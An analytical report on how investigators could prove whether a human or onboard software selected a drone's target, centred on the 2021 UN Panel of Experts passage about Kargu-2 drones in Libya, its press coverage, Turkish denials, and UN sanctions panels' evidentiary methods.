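# Investigating After an Attack Whether a Human Chose the Target

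## What would an investigator have to prove?

Some armed drones let an operator watch the drone's video and choose what to strike, but can also use onboard software to pick out a target and attack it with no operator involved. The aircraft looks the same in both cases. After an attack, an investigator has to use whatever evidence survives, such as wreckage, memory chips, video, military records and witness accounts, to establish whether a human or the software chose the target.

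Whether a human chose the target bears on responsibility. The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, who must do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military objective. If an operator chose the target, an investigator looks at what that operator saw in the last minutes. If software chose it, the investigator looks at earlier decisions by whoever set the search area, loaded the target descriptions and launched the weapon. The two main cases are the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as autonomous weapons, and a drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

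### One attack, step by step

An engagement is a single attack by a weapon on a particular target, from launch or activation to impact. CNAS (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes it as a sequence of actions, any of which engineers may automate: finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot, and steering the weapon to the target. A loitering munition, for example, is an expendable armed drone that flies over an area until it has a target and then dives on it.

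In the planning stage, which comes first, people decide what sort of thing to attack, where, and during which hours. If the drone carries recognition software, people have by this stage also done the work that Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, lists in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). They have chosen the criteria that define a category of targets, built the "target profile" against which the weapon compares what its sensors detect, and set how confident a match must be.

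Then someone launches the drone. An operator may fly it to the area by video, or an autopilot may follow a route. During the search, a person may watch the camera feed, or software may scan it. Either a person or the weapon then selects the target, which means singling out one particular object or person to attack. Finally, the drone dives, steered manually or automatically.

An investigator who finds that one of these steps was automated learns little about the others. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Many precision-guided munitions move and detonate on their own, and some also navigate on their own, but a person has done the targeting. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, by contrast, finds targets automatically with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous.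 A human could therefore have chosen the target of a drone that flew its route, searched and dived without help.

### Four arrangements

In practice the steps combine in four ways that an investigator has to tell apart.

An operator may see the target on a screen, choose it and steer the drone into it. This requires a working link to the drone until shortly before impact.

With terminal lock-on, the operator still chooses the target by marking a vehicle on the screen. Software then keeps that vehicle in view and steers the drone through the last part of the flight, so the drone can still hit the vehicle if the link fails after the operator marks it.

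A weapon may also fly to a fixed point that someone set beforehand. It needs no operator in flight and no ability to recognise anything, because it strikes a location. Whoever entered the coordinates chose the target, perhaps hours earlier and perhaps on bad information.

Finally, people may send the weapon to an area and leave it to pick the target. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition built to destroy air-defence radars. According to the Lieber Institute article, a crew can launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is. The weapon circles until it detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. People decided in advance that hostile radars were legitimate targets, but nobody decided to attack this particular one. Sari gives the example of a weapon that searches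 for mobile rocket launchers. Its users can settle beforehand that launchers are military objectives, but whether the object the sensor detects is a launcher or an ice-cream van remains open until after launch.

Only this last arrangement produces an autonomous engagement, an attack in which the weapon, not a person, selected the target. But the outward signs that people most often take for autonomy also fit the other arrangements. A drone that struck with no radio link to its operator may have locked on to a target the operator had marked, flown to coordinates, or chosen the target itself. A smooth, machine-steered dive is equally consistent with terminal lock-on and autonomous selection.

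### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most useful definition for this purpose comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that a person only has to activate, after which it can "select and engage one or more targets" by itself ("engage" means apply force). Information from the weapon's sensors triggers the strike, based on a generalised target profile such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines. Automatic navigation does not make a weapon autonomous, and neither does "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined, so the definition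 excludes three of the four arrangements.

The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. Its 2023 directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the removal of "human". But the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, so the change matters less than it seems to. A weapon that meets the US definition counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. The directive also has a "semi-autonomous" category, which includes fire-and-forget missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense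 Primer* (2022) describes these weapons as ones that "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" chosen by a human operator.

The newest wording comes from UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, examines the text phrase by phrase. The text describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It is a working characterization and is not binding. In November the convention's review conference stopped short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous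 weapons* (2026).

The important word in the Geneva text for an investigator is "capable". Before the text was adopted, the chair said on the record that a system's classification depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. The words "can select" in the American definition have the same effect. Both definitions classify types of weapon. A drone that can pick its own targets is still an autonomous weapon when an operator flies it by hand into a truck, so proving that an army used an autonomous weapon does not prove that the engagement was autonomous.

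### One attack under two definitions

Suppose an operator watches six army trucks leave a depot, marks the column as the target and releases the drone. The drone's software compares the vehicles with a stored profile, and the drone dives on the fourth.

Under the American categories this looks semi-autonomous, since a person selected a specific target group and the drone attacked within it. The Geneva text points the same way, since it excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" that a person chose. The chair's example was a particular formation that the attacking personnel had identified. On a literal reading of the Red Cross definition, however, the weapon selected the truck, because sensor data and a profile determined which of six crews died and no person intervened after release.

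Delegates in Geneva saw this difficulty. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026, also an automatic transcript), Bangladesh's delegate asked for "a group of specific targets" instead, so that a human would have determined each target in the group. Panama and Colombia attributed the same preference to the ICRC. Ireland, supporting a Brazilian proposal, said that the longer a weapon operates and the further it ranges, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. If a civilian bus joins the column ten minutes after the operator marked it, the operator has chosen the group without assessing the bus.

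There would have been no disagreement if the order had been to attack any army truck on that road. Under the chair's statement, a system can still be called autonomous if it chooses its own target from within a given class. A sound report on the column would state that a person picked the column and software picked the truck, and let readers apply whichever definition they prefer.

Human control is broader than target selection. It covers all the decisions people make about an attack, from setting the area, target type and time to picking or confirming the particular target. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that operators who programmed a drone for a mission exercised a form of control even if they never steered it. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, told the Geneva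 meeting that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use. A government accused of autonomous killing can therefore truthfully say that humans were in control without saying who or what selected the victim.

Even a confirmed human choice may involve little judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's observation that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations exercises hardly any. This is a serious point about responsibility, but it does not change who selected the target, so an investigator should treat responsibility as a separate question.

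### Six findings

To reach a conclusion about a particular attack, an investigator has to establish six separate facts.

1. Weapon identity: what struck the target. Fragments, markings and serial numbers may settle the make and model. One model can leave the factory in several versions, though, and soldiers modify drones in the field, so the name alone does not establish what this drone could do.

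2. Capability: whether this individual weapon could have selected a target. It would need autonomy-capable hardware, meaning a camera and an onboard computer able to run target-recognition software. Sales literature is weak evidence here. UNIDIR rates contractors' claims of artificial intelligence about as credible as a malign actor's denials. And a capable computer may have been running nothing more than an autopilot.

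3. Installed software: which programs, versions and target profiles the drone carried. A recognition program might only draw boxes around vehicles on an operator's screen, or hold a lock on a vehicle the operator has marked. A program able to do more may have sat unused.

4. Mode in use: whether, on this flight, the software had to wait for a person's choice or could go ahead without one. An operator may be able to change the mode during the flight, so the setting at launch need not be the setting at impact.

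5. Who or what selected the target. A drone in a mode that permits autonomous selection may still have struck something its operator marked first. The reverse can happen as well, because the selecting software need not be on the drone. In a network of sensors and weapons, as the EJIL: Talk! post explains, one node may detect a candidate target, another validate it and a third attack. A simple drone with no recognition software could have flown to coordinates that a computer elsewhere produced, with or without a person's approval.

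6. Who launched the weapon, and with what instructions. A perfect record of the drone's behaviour would not identify the unit that sent it or the limits its commanders set. This finding leads to attribution, which means establishing which state, unit or person is responsible.

Reporters tend to skip over the gaps in this list, most often by assuming that a drone that could choose its target did so. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, did not make that assumption about Libya. He told The Verge in 2021 that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but "we don't necessarily know if it was". The interview is reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

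An investigator need not prove every item on the list in order. Footage from the operator's screen showing a cursor settling on a car and the drone following it down could establish who selected the target, even before anyone had identified the drone's software. Without such direct evidence, the investigator has to work through the list step by step, and most of what can be recovered from the ground helps only with the early steps.

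### A setting that leaves no mark

The difficulty is greatest for the fourth finding. Two drones can have the same camera, computer, software and warhead, yet one must wait for an operator to mark a target while the other may attack any match above a set confidence level. The difference may be one stored value or a line in the mission file that the crew loaded before launch, neither of which changes the drone's parts or casing.

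Weapons already in use work like this. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a recognition mode that compares the view from its seeker with target types it has learned. According to the Lieber Institute article, the user defines a policy that determines whether the bomb may go on to attack a secondary target. An investigator could not tell from the craters of two SPICE-250s whether their policies had differed. The analyst Zak Kallenborn made the same point about another weapon in the interview that Rešlová reprints: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

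Traces of the setting may remain in the drone's memory if it survived the explosion, in the ground station, in recorded video, or in the crew's recollections. The side that carried out the attack normally controls all of these except the drone's memory.

### Evidence and proof

Investigators can identify the weapon and its main components from wreckage. Recovered electronics may hold software, settings or flight logs. Video from the drone or a bystander can show how the weapon moved and sometimes what its operator saw. Witnesses can describe the attack, and a member of the launching crew could describe the orders. Open-source investigators work from public material such as videos, satellite images and social media posts. International inquiries, such as those by the UN's panels of experts, can gather all of this evidence and question governments. These panels are small independent teams that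 monitor compliance with Security Council sanctions.

The value of this evidence also depends on its chain of custody and on the standard of proof. Chain of custody is the documented record of who held a piece of evidence from recovery to analysis. It matters a great deal when the crucial fact is a stored value that someone with the right cable might alter. Standard of proof is how sure an investigating body must be before it states a finding. A court trying a commander needs far more certainty than a panel reporting a probable sanctions breach. The same fragments may be enough to identify the drone but far from enough to conclude that its software chose the people it killed.

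## What did the UN report on Libya find, and on what evidence?

The claim that a Kargu-2 hunted people on its own comes from one paragraph of the 548-page final report that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) sent to the Security Council in March 2021. The panel monitors the Council's arms embargo on Libya. The report covered a year in which the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, with Turkish help, broke a siege by Khalifa Haftar's forces, whose suppliers included the United Arab Emirates and Russia.

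In paragraphs 60 to 65, under the heading "Impact on conflict dynamics", the Panel explained how banned weapons had changed the war and why Haftar lost western Libya. At the end of 2019, Haftar's jets, helicopters and armed drones dominated the air over most of the country. Turkey then sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and guns, which took those aircraft out of the fight. It also sent advisers, howitzers and rocket launchers. The Kargu-2 is one item in this list, and the Panel did not try to reconstruct any single drone attack.

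### The wording of paragraph 63

The Panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It described the attackers as "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions" as examples of the autonomous systems. It said these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

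The combat aerial vehicles were mostly Bayraktar TB-2s, much larger Turkish drones that a crew flies from the ground. The Panel wrote that these "or" loitering munitions made the attacks, without separating the two, so readers can't tell from the sentence which weapon hit which convoy, or what share of the attacks the Kargu-2 made.

The phrase "remotely engaged" is not evidence for or against autonomy. It might suggest an operator at a distance, but the Panel used "remote" loosely. In the following paragraphs it wrote of "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" when it meant unmanned aircraft in general.

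"Programmed to attack" describes how somebody had set up the weapons. The Panel did not describe an attack that a weapon carried out while set up that way. It wrote that the drones did not require a link to their operators, but not that they had no link. Terminal lock-on and flight to fixed coordinates do not require a link either.

The best support for an autonomous reading is the word "find". "Fire and forget" usually describes a missile that homes on a target its crew has already chosen. A weapon that also finds its target must look for one after launch, so the Panel probably meant more than terminal lock-on. But the Panel was describing a capability, which the drone's crew may not have used.

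The UN's French and Russian translations lost this distinction. The French version says the weapons were "en mode d'autoguidage automatique" (in automatic homing mode), and the Russian version describes full use of an autonomous guidance mode. The Chinese and Spanish versions still refer to a capability. The original is in English, so the French and Russian wording adds no evidence, but it gave readers a firmer statement about the mode in use than the Panel had made.

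### Casualties, dates and places

In paragraph 64, the Panel wrote "These suffered significant casualties". "These" refers to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, though the sentence looks like a report of deaths. The sentence before it describes how combat drones and autonomous weapons together defeated the Pantsirs, which the Emirates had supplied to Haftar. The Panel added that the losses occurred "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", a phrase that fits a missile system but not soldiers, because it means that crews tracked targets with cameras instead of radar to avoid jamming.

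The Chinese, Russian and Spanish translators took the sentence to mean losses of equipment. Only the French translator wrote that Haftar's forces had lost many fighters, and even those deaths would be from the whole air campaign, including TB-2 strikes. Weeks of drone attacks on retreating columns very probably killed people, but the Panel did not attribute any deaths to a Kargu-2.

The Panel's report contains no evidence of a Kargu-2 in action in March 2020, when news reports usually place the event. The prime minister in Tripoli announced Operation Peace Storm, the offensive during which the drones appeared, on 27 March, though another paragraph of the report says the operation started on 23 March. Haftar's retreat then lasted more than two months. His forces left the Watiyah air base on 18 May, and there was heavy fighting around Qasr Bin Ghashir, south of Tripoli, until they withdrew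 in early June. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists 27 May 2020 as the "date identified" for the Kargu-2. The first drones may have arrived well before anyone identified one, so a March attack is possible.

The Panel was far more specific when it examined a particular attack. For the air strike on Tripoli's military academy on 4 January 2020, it gave the date, counted 30 dead cadets and reproduced a Libyan technical committee's report, which had matched the fragments to a Chinese-made Blue Arrow 7 missile. For the attack on Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June, which killed 17 civilians, it stated that its images were too coarse to identify the munitions. The Kargu-2 passage gives no comparable details and mentions no such limits in the evidence.

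### The sources behind the passage

What the Panel wrote about autonomous weapons has no footnote of its own. The only reference that covers it is footnote 43, at the heading of the section, which serves all six paragraphs. It lists:

- confidential military sources
- reporting by UNSMIL, the UN's mission in Libya
- a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, a research institute
- an article from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank
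- the Panel's own continuing analysis
- social media commentary

Any of these sources might be the basis for the sentence about programming. A Turkish adviser or Libyan officer who had prepared the drones for flight could have told the Panel how they were set, which would be good evidence about the mode in use. A social media post, or a claim copied from the manufacturer's website, would be almost worthless as evidence of that. The report gives one footnote for six paragraphs, so a reader cannot tell which kind of source the Panel had. Turkey also gave the Panel no detailed answers about arms supplies.

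The Panel also did not say how confident it was in the sentence, though it did for other matters. In the same paragraph, it wrote that another Turkish drone, the Anka, had "probably" contributed surveillance.

The Panel cited no source for the claim, though some readers have thought it did. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that a footnote attributed the information to a single confidential source. Footnote 47 in the paragraph does read "Confidential source", but it belongs to the next sentence, in which the Panel described how Koral, a Turkish electronic warfare system, had jammed Haftar's drones. The mistake makes the claim look more traceable than it is. It also makes the evidence look thinner than it may have been, because several confidential sources could have contributed to the section.

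### Evidence that the drone was in Libya

The Panel gave separate evidence that the drone was in Libya. Its embargo table lists the Kargu-2 as military materiel that Turkey transferred to Libya, and cites annex 30, a one-page infographic. The Panel says such infographics provide the details and evidence of the major violations, and the violation in this case was the delivery. The term for the Kargu-2 in both the table and the annex is "loitering munition", while the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems" appears in the narrative paragraphs.

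A remark in the table giving a confidence level above 80 per cent "based on wreckage imagery" has caused confusion. It refers to the Anka, which the Panel identified on 19 April 2020, but when text is copied from the English PDF, the rows are lost and the remark appears below the Kargu-2. The other language versions keep the rows intact, and all of them show the remark beside the Anka and a blank space for remarks on the Kargu-2. So the Panel did not state in the table that it had identified a Kargu-2 from wreckage, or how sure it was.

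The same table includes a Harpy, an Israeli weapon that seeks out and attacks radars. The Panel dated its identification to 6 April 2020 and named no state as responsible. The phrase "other loitering munitions" in paragraph 63 could well include it. The entry records only a delivery, so it doesn't prove an autonomous engagement. But a Harpy selects its own target in ordinary use, whereas a crew can fly a Kargu-2 by hand. The Harpy is therefore at least as good a candidate as the Kargu-2 for a weapon in Libya that attacked something no person had picked.

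### How the press told the story

The passage went unnoticed at first. The second correction to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Rapport final du Groupe d'experts sur la Libye* (2021), dated 18 May 2021, dealt with Italy's entry in a table of correspondence. The passage drew wide attention after the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote about the report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kallenborn's central sentence was conditional. According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, he wrote "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case.

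Many outlets kept some of that caution. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* (2021) noted that the Panel had not explicitly determined whether the drone killed anyone, though the article also mentioned a "March 2020 skirmish", which the Panel never described. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* made the same reservation about deaths, as did *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, an article archived by News Sniffer. The archived article also reported that the UN declined to comment on the report.

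Other accounts dropped the conditions. Aviation Week stated an autonomous attack as fact in its headline, but wrote in its first sentence only that a drone "may have attacked". Military Africa (2021) went furthest, writing that the drone had "hunted down" and killed a human target without instructions to do so. The Panel described the targets as convoys and retreating troops over the course of a campaign, and Military Africa reduced this to one drone and one victim. The EurAsian Times put "human control" in quotation marks when it described the allegation, although the Panel did not use that phrase in paragraphs 60 to 65.

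The campaign group Stop Killer Robots changed the meaning of the Panel's sentence in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* by shortening it to "remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems", with the Kargu-2 as an example. The omitted words include "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", so the quotation leaves out the piloted drones and attributes every attack to autonomous systems. The group's broader statement, that the report revealed the use of autonomous weapons, is easier to defend because the usual definitions are based on what a weapon can do. Most readers, however, would take the statement to mean that the drones had chosen whom to attack.

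### The Turkish denials

Before the denials, STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, described on its website an autonomous mode in which artificial intelligence identifies a target, according to Aviation Week. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) reports that the company's description included real-time image processing, machine-learning software on board and swarms of up to 20 drones. These claims make it plausible that the Kargu-2 could select a target, though a company selling weapons has reason to exaggerate. They are also a possible source for the Panel's sentence, since someone who had read them could have written much the same thing without any information from Libya.

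After the story spread, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone used autonomous technology to attack targets. The EurAsian Times quoted him as stressing the need for "a manual operator pressing a button". The headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports a broader denial, that the drone has the capability at all. To test the claim about the button, an investigator would need to know what the operator sees when pressing it. If the screen shows one marked vehicle, a person has selected the target, but if the button only permits the drone to attack whatever it recognises, the software has selected it.

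In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". But he said that in practice the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order and never attacked a target that was not "100% determined". Demir added that even the flight to the target took place under human control.

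Anonymous Turkish military sources gave Al-Monitor a slightly different account. They confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya several times and had both autonomous and manual modes, but denied that the drones had been allowed to use artificial intelligence to select and hit targets. They said the drones flew to the target area autonomously and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. Autonomous flight is hard to reconcile with Demir's statement about flight, unless Demir meant only that people had set the route.

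The sources' account is still useful because they spoke for the accused side and confirmed that the drone was in Libya and had an autonomous mode, the two facts that side had most reason to play down. On the disputed point, the sources and Demir described rules and general practice but offered no video or records from a particular flight. A rule is some evidence of what crews did, but crews can break rules. It is also unclear whose rules applied. Demir spoke about the Turkish armed forces, while the Panel described an offensive by forces affiliated with the Tripoli government, with Turkish advisers in support. The Panel did not identify who launched the drones. If Libyan fighters launched them, Turkish procedure might not have applied.

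### What specialists made of it

Specialists who read the text mostly agreed that it left the main question open. Kallenborn thought a historic event might have happened. Jack McDonald, a lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the drone could operate autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had. Neither treated an autonomous killing as established, so their positions were closer than the coverage suggested. The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* answered that "the reality is messier". The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), likewise starts from the uncertainty over whether anyone was killed.

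According to an analysis on Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, the fighting and the pandemic forced the Panel to gather most of its material from a distance, so it relied on testimony and social media. The analysis argued that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how anyone could state that they had flown entirely on their own.

This argument is persuasive when applied to witnesses on the ground, since a soldier running from a drone cannot tell whether it has a live link to an operator. It is less persuasive when applied to the Panel's confidential military sources, because someone on the launching side could have known the drone's settings without intercepting anything. Intercepted steering commands up to the moment of impact would point strongly to an operator, but radio silence would not show whether a human had chosen the target.

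The report contains some circumstantial evidence that the drones flew without a data link. The Panel recorded that Haftar's forces had acquired a commercial anti-drone gun by 20 March 2020, and that operatives of the Russian company Wagner gave them expertise in electronic countermeasures. Such equipment typically jams a drone's radio link, so the other side had a practical reason to prefer drones that could finish an attack without that link. This makes the Panel's sentence about connectivity more believable, but it does not favour autonomous target selection over terminal lock-on, which would also let a drone finish an attack after losing its link.

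### The report against the six findings

For its own purpose, the Panel hardly needed to know who or what had chosen the targets, because Turkey breached the embargo by delivering Kargu-2s to Libya, however anyone used them afterwards. The report contributes little toward the six findings that an investigator of an autonomous engagement would need.

| Finding | What the Panel provided | Established? |
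|---|---|---|
| Weapon identity | An embargo entry and annex for the Kargu-2, but no identified weapon for any particular strike | Presence in Libya, yes; use in a specific attack, no |
| Capability | A statement that the weapons could find and attack targets without a link, but no account of a technical examination | Plausible, given STM's description and the Turkish military sources, but not proved |
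| Installed software | Nothing on programs, versions or target profiles | No |
| Mode in use | The words "were programmed", with no traceable source | Asserted only |
| Who or what selected the target | No description of an individual engagement | No |
| Who launched it, with what instructions | Turkey as supplier and the Tripoli government's forces as the side on the offensive, but no crew, unit or orders | No |

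## How do UN sanctions panels establish facts about weapons?

The Libya panel had evidence that Turkey delivered Kargu-2s, but little about what any of them did afterwards. This is in large part because an arms embargo forbids supply, so the experts who monitor one investigate what a weapon is, how it arrived and who sent it. Of the six findings needed to prove an autonomous engagement, they routinely investigate only the weapon's identity.

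### Members, mandate and powers

The UN Secretary-General appoints a panel's members in consultation with the sanctions committee they will serve, which includes all 15 members of the Security Council. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya had a coordinator and five other experts. They aimed for consensus, but where they disagreed, five of the six had to support a text before it went into the report. All six had to support a recommendation to sanction a person or group.

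Panels work on short mandates that the Security Council has to keep renewing. Radio Tamazuj's *UN Security Council extends Sudan sanctions for one year* describes a typical timetable, in which the Council extended the Sudan panel's mandate to 12 October 2026 and asked for an interim report by 12 March and a final one by 13 July.

A panel cannot search a warehouse, seize a drone or compel anyone to testify. The Council calls on states to give the panel information, and the panel can report those that refuse. The Libya panel reported Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates for "repeated non-compliance" with the Council's request. It also criticised five states for failing to inspect suspicious cargo bound for Libya, though the Council had only "urged" inspections.

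The embargo requires states to prevent the "direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer" of arms to Libya. The Panel counted each flight into Libya by a military aircraft as a separate violation, whatever the aircraft did there.

The Panel examined some attacks because it also reported on violations of humanitarian law. It concluded that the January 2020 air strike on Tripoli's military academy was "almost certainly" unlawful, because the cadets were not preparing for any specific hostile act and the Panel had no evidence that the academy served as a base for other military purposes. The Panel could reach this conclusion from facts about the people and place the missile hit, so it did not investigate how the attacker had chosen the building.

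### From a fragment to a supplier

Under UN guidance, panels should go and look for themselves where they can, and take photographs. Pandemic restrictions kept the Libya panel out of the country until a single trip in late November 2020. For most of the year it relied on other people's photographs, satellite images the UN bought from private companies, and commercial databases of ship and aircraft movements. Smuggling crews adapted by pausing unloading during the 90 minutes each day when commercial satellites could photograph the port, or by working at night, and by stacking containers to hide the cargo. Both Libyan sides also cracked down on social media posts.

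Experts use clear photographs of wreckage or ammunition to identify the model from its shape and components. They then look for markings, such as a serial number, which identifies one item, or a lot number, which identifies a production batch. Investigators found rifle cartridges from lot A421 near Tarhunah, Libya, in positions that Russian mercenaries had abandoned. The Russian manufacturer had produced the lot in November 2019, so the cartridges could not have come from Libyan stocks that predated the 2011 arms embargo.

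A panel then writes to the manufacturer to ask who bought the batch. Krusik, which made a 120 mm mortar bomb found with Haftar's forces, confirmed that it had supplied the bomb to the United Arab Emirates, and the Panel named the Emirates as responsible. That finding depended on Krusik having kept sales records and being willing to share them. When the Panel asked another manufacturer about armoured vehicles that closely resembled its Tundra model, the company denied that they were Tundras and offered no other explanation.

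Sometimes a panel can identify only a weapon's model. In April 2020 the Panel identified a Warmate, another loitering munition, in Libya, but listed it in a table of violations by "unidentified suppliers and users". The Panel also cautioned that the country where a weapon was made was not always involved in the violation.

The UN panel on North Korea faced the same limit when it investigated a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. Its experts travelled to Ukraine that April, examined the debris and identified a North Korean Hwasong-11 ballistic missile. That was strong evidence of a breach, because the Council bans North Korea from exporting arms. But the experts could not independently establish where the missile had been launched or who had launched it. They had to rely on Ukrainian trajectory data, which indicated a launch from Russian territory.

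Weapons are harder to trace when fighters build them from ordinary commercial parts, because the maker of a hobby engine or a circuit board may have sold it lawfully to a shop. *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026), from Khabar Agency, a Yemeni news outlet hostile to the Houthi movement, reports that the UN panel on Yemen found the Houthis expanding local manufacture and assembly with commercial electronics. Days later the Security Council renewed its Yemen sanctions and, according to Utusan Malaysia's *UNSC sepakat sekat pengeluaran dron, peluru berpandu Houthi* (2026), acted to restrict the supply of dual-use components for Houthi drones and missiles. Local assembly also makes target selection harder to investigate, because there is no factory specification showing what the finished drone could do.

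### Sources, replies and review

Panels also rely on people they cannot name. The Libya panel withheld sources' identities where naming them would have put them at unacceptable risk, and placed the evidence in secure UN archives. This is reasonable, but readers then need some other way to judge the source.

In a long annex on "Project Opus", a private military operation in support of Haftar, the Panel numbered its confidential sources. For a meeting in Cairo, it cited one source who had been present (CS27) and another (CS4) who had heard about it from a third (CS8). Readers can tell which account is first-hand and notice when several claims rest on the same person. The footnote behind the Kargu-2 passage lists "confidential military sources" alongside published articles, UN reporting and other material, but does not number them. Citing the military sources as the Opus annex did would have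 shown how directly any of them knew about the drones' settings without exposing anyone.

The Panel accepted officials' public statements and service providers' mobile phone records as factual unless it established otherwise. It treated social media as evidence only if several independent or technical sources supported it.

Before naming a person or company, a panel should normally offer an "opportunity to reply". It may decline if the offer would endanger sources, prompt someone to move assets or otherwise damage the investigation. Steven Lodge, whom the Panel identified as the leader of the Opus ground team, used his reply to deny breaching the embargo. He wrote that no helicopters had arrived while his team was in Benghazi. The Panel answered that three Gazelle helicopters had landed at 10:36 on 29 June 2019, eleven hours before the team's stated departure, and that the air waybill gave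 Lodge's name and phone number as the contact on arrival. Lodge stood by his statement. The Panel printed it in full with its own comments, so readers can compare the two accounts.

Lodge also complained that he had to respond without seeing the evidence. The Panel at first refused to give him copies because they might forewarn other people under investigation, but it later shared documents with his lawyer. A court would not convict anyone on evidence the defence could not examine, which is one reason to treat a panel's findings as a starting point for a prosecution rather than a substitute for one.

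Finally, the report goes to the sanctions committee. The Libya committee received the 2021 report on 18 February and considered it on 5 March. Its members are diplomats, who can question the experts but do not repeat the investigation. They are not neutral either. The Panel had found that two members, Russia and the United States, had breached the embargo, the United States by flying a captured Pantsir air-defence system out of Libya.

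### The standard of proof

The common guidance for panels is a 2006 report by a Security Council working group (S/2006/997). It calls for verified documents, concrete evidence and on-site observation. When experts cannot inspect something themselves, they should corroborate it through several independent sources, giving more weight to first-hand witnesses and the main actors in an event. These standards are not binding. In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, the Security Council only took note of them "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note as well.

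According to the *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, representatives of expert groups considered it desirable for panels to have clear, public methods, including standards of evidence. This was partly because states that understood how a panel worked might be more willing to share information with it.

The Libya panel described its methods in annex 3 of the 2021 report. Its general rule is to meet the "highest achievable" standard of proof. This describes effort more than certainty, because the achievable standard falls when the experts cannot travel or governments do not answer. The rule also sets no minimum standard for findings about weapons supplies.

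An appendix on humanitarian law and human rights is stricter, but it contradicts itself. It first allows a finding when the Panel has "reasonable grounds to believe" that an incident happened as described and several sources show who was responsible. The next sentence gives the standard of proof as "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is much higher. At the International Criminal Court, judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, but proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A reader cannot tell which standard the Panel applied in a given case.

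For attacks on civilians with explosive weapons, the same appendix requires at least three kinds of evidence from a list of ten. The list includes:

- at least two eyewitnesses or victims
- a person or organisation that has investigated the incident independently
- technical evidence, with images from at least two unrelated sources
- satellite images of the site
- statements by the party responsible

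Experts can often identify who carried out an air strike from the crater or photographs of fragments, and work out the direction of mortar fire from the pattern of marks on the ground. These methods work well for establishing what exploded and where it came from, but the list does not mention flight logs, recovered software or video from the weapon, which could help show whether a person chose the target. In any case, the appendix did not apply to the Kargu-2 passage, which the Panel wrote as part of its account of the embargo.

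### A night flight from Abu Dhabi

The Panel's method works best on cases such as smuggling flights. Nobody from the Panel saw inside the cargo planes that flew from the Emirates towards eastern Libya, so the Panel drew up 12 indicators of an illicit flight. They include unusual traffic on a little-used route, unloading in darkness, a tracking signal that disappears, incomplete papers and an operator with no website.

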